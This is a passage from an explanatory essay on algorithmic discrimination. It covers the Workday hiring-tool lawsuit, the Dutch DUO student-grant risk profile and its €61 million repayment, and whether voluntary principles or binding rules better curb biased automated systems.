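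None of these rulings establishes that the tools discriminate, and the applicants are struggling to get evidence that they do. In May 2026 a magistrate judge ruled that Workday could keep its bias tests secret. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing* that attorney-client privilege protected the tests because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice. All three work for a firm that defends employers, and they recommend that other companies organise their testing the same way. The judge also ruled that Workday did not have to hand over its customers' applicant data because it did not control that data, although some of those customers had told the applicants to get it from Workday.

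The applicants won access to Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these reports may show what it knew about disparities. But a company can say publicly that it tests for bias and keep the results private, which is roughly the opposite of what Local Law 144 is meant to achieve.

On 10 November 2026, Workday asked the judge to break up the group of older applicants and to refuse to certify classes based on race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports Workday's arguments that employers make the decisions, that there is no evidence its tools scored most of the people who joined, and that the data contain no ages. Workday also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature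 as from the nearly 500 that had not.

That last comparison is weaker than it sounds. If an applicant's chance of an interview is 3% at employers without the feature and 2% at those with it, the applicant could easily get no interviews after 50 applications to each group, even though the feature cut the chance by a third. Workday's stronger argument is that employers set up the tools differently, which makes it harder to treat millions of applications as one case. The judge will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, four years after the lawsuit began.

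### The Dutch student grant checks

Dutch students who live away from their parents get a larger grant, and the national student finance agency, DUO, checks whether recipients actually live away from home. Between 2012 and 2023, DUO chose whom to investigate partly by using a simple risk profile. Students scored higher if they were young, in vocational education or registered at an address near their parents. Investigators could visit their homes, and students who broke the rules had to repay money and could be fined.

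The profile did not use ethnicity, but its features together acted as a proxy for it. Students with a migration background are more likely to be in vocational education, and many live in the same city as their parents. In June 2023 Dutch journalists reported that nearly all the students lawyers had represented in these cases had a migration background. The minister responsible stopped the use of the profile and ordered an inquiry. In March 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination, and that November it announced it would set aside about €61 million to repay more than 10,000 students.

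DUO held no data on migration background, so it could not have calculated an impact ratio from its own files. The non-profit Algorithm Audit later measured the disparity using totals from Statistics Netherlands, the national statistics office, which could match the students to population records without releasing anyone's details. The government could have asked for the same analysis in 2012.

This was the largest payment in any of these cases, though the system was much simpler than the AI in most of the others. The law against indirect discrimination applied throughout the eleven years DUO used the profile, but it did not lead anyone at the agency to check the profile's effects. Once journalists had found the pattern, however, the government had to do more than promise improvement.

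### Speed and reach against enforcement

Supporters of voluntary rules can point out that governments can agree on them quickly. The OECD adopted its principles in 2019, while the EU's legal requirements for training data will not apply to most high-risk systems until December 2027. The principles also cover far more countries than any one statute, and later laws can borrow from them. The White House's nonbinding Blueprint seems to have influenced state rules in this way.

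Speed is a weaker argument for voluntary principles if the aim is to change how companies behave. Governments could agree on the OECD's principles quickly partly because the principles left hard questions open, such as how large a gap between demographic groups is too large. The fastest documented improvement came from the face audit, which worked because it tested named products. It led three companies to update those products faster than any of the lawsuits produced a result. A voluntary framework would probably achieve more if it required companies to let outsiders run such tests, but that requirement would have to be binding.

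Binding rules can give outsiders access to a company's information. Massachusetts investigators could read Earnest's internal messages, and even the applicants suing Workday have obtained some documents that the company wanted to withhold. Binding rules can also require a company to keep testing after the publicity has faded. But they have been slow. The Earnest settlement came almost eight years after the company dropped the disputed input. They also depend on someone being willing to enforce them. Local Law 144 is binding, yet it has probably changed less than the face audit did, and the federal agencies behind the Meta settlement have since turned away from disparate impact.

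These cases are not a controlled comparison of voluntary principles and binding rules, so they don't establish which works better. They involve different technologies and periods, and their outcomes, such as a fall in error rates, a published report and a repayment, can't be measured on one scale. The cases are also a biased sample. Regulators and claimants pursue companies they already suspect, employers choose whether to publish an audit, and a company that followed a principle and fixed its model may have left no public record. The absence of such successes from the record could make voluntary principles look less effective than they are.

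The causes also overlap, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement came from publicity, how much from the court and how much from Meta's wish to avoid another lawsuit. Journalists and researchers had published evidence about Meta's adverts for years before the government sued. Meta had already settled a case with housing groups in 2019, and it later voluntarily applied the 2022 correction to job and credit adverts.

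The paired adverts are the exception, because they compare the same advert with and without the correction. They show what the correction did, but not what Meta would have built without a settlement. A city could better estimate the effect of the rules themselves by phasing them in. It could require a randomly chosen half of its large employers to audit their hiring tools a year before the rest, and collect selection rates from both halves throughout.
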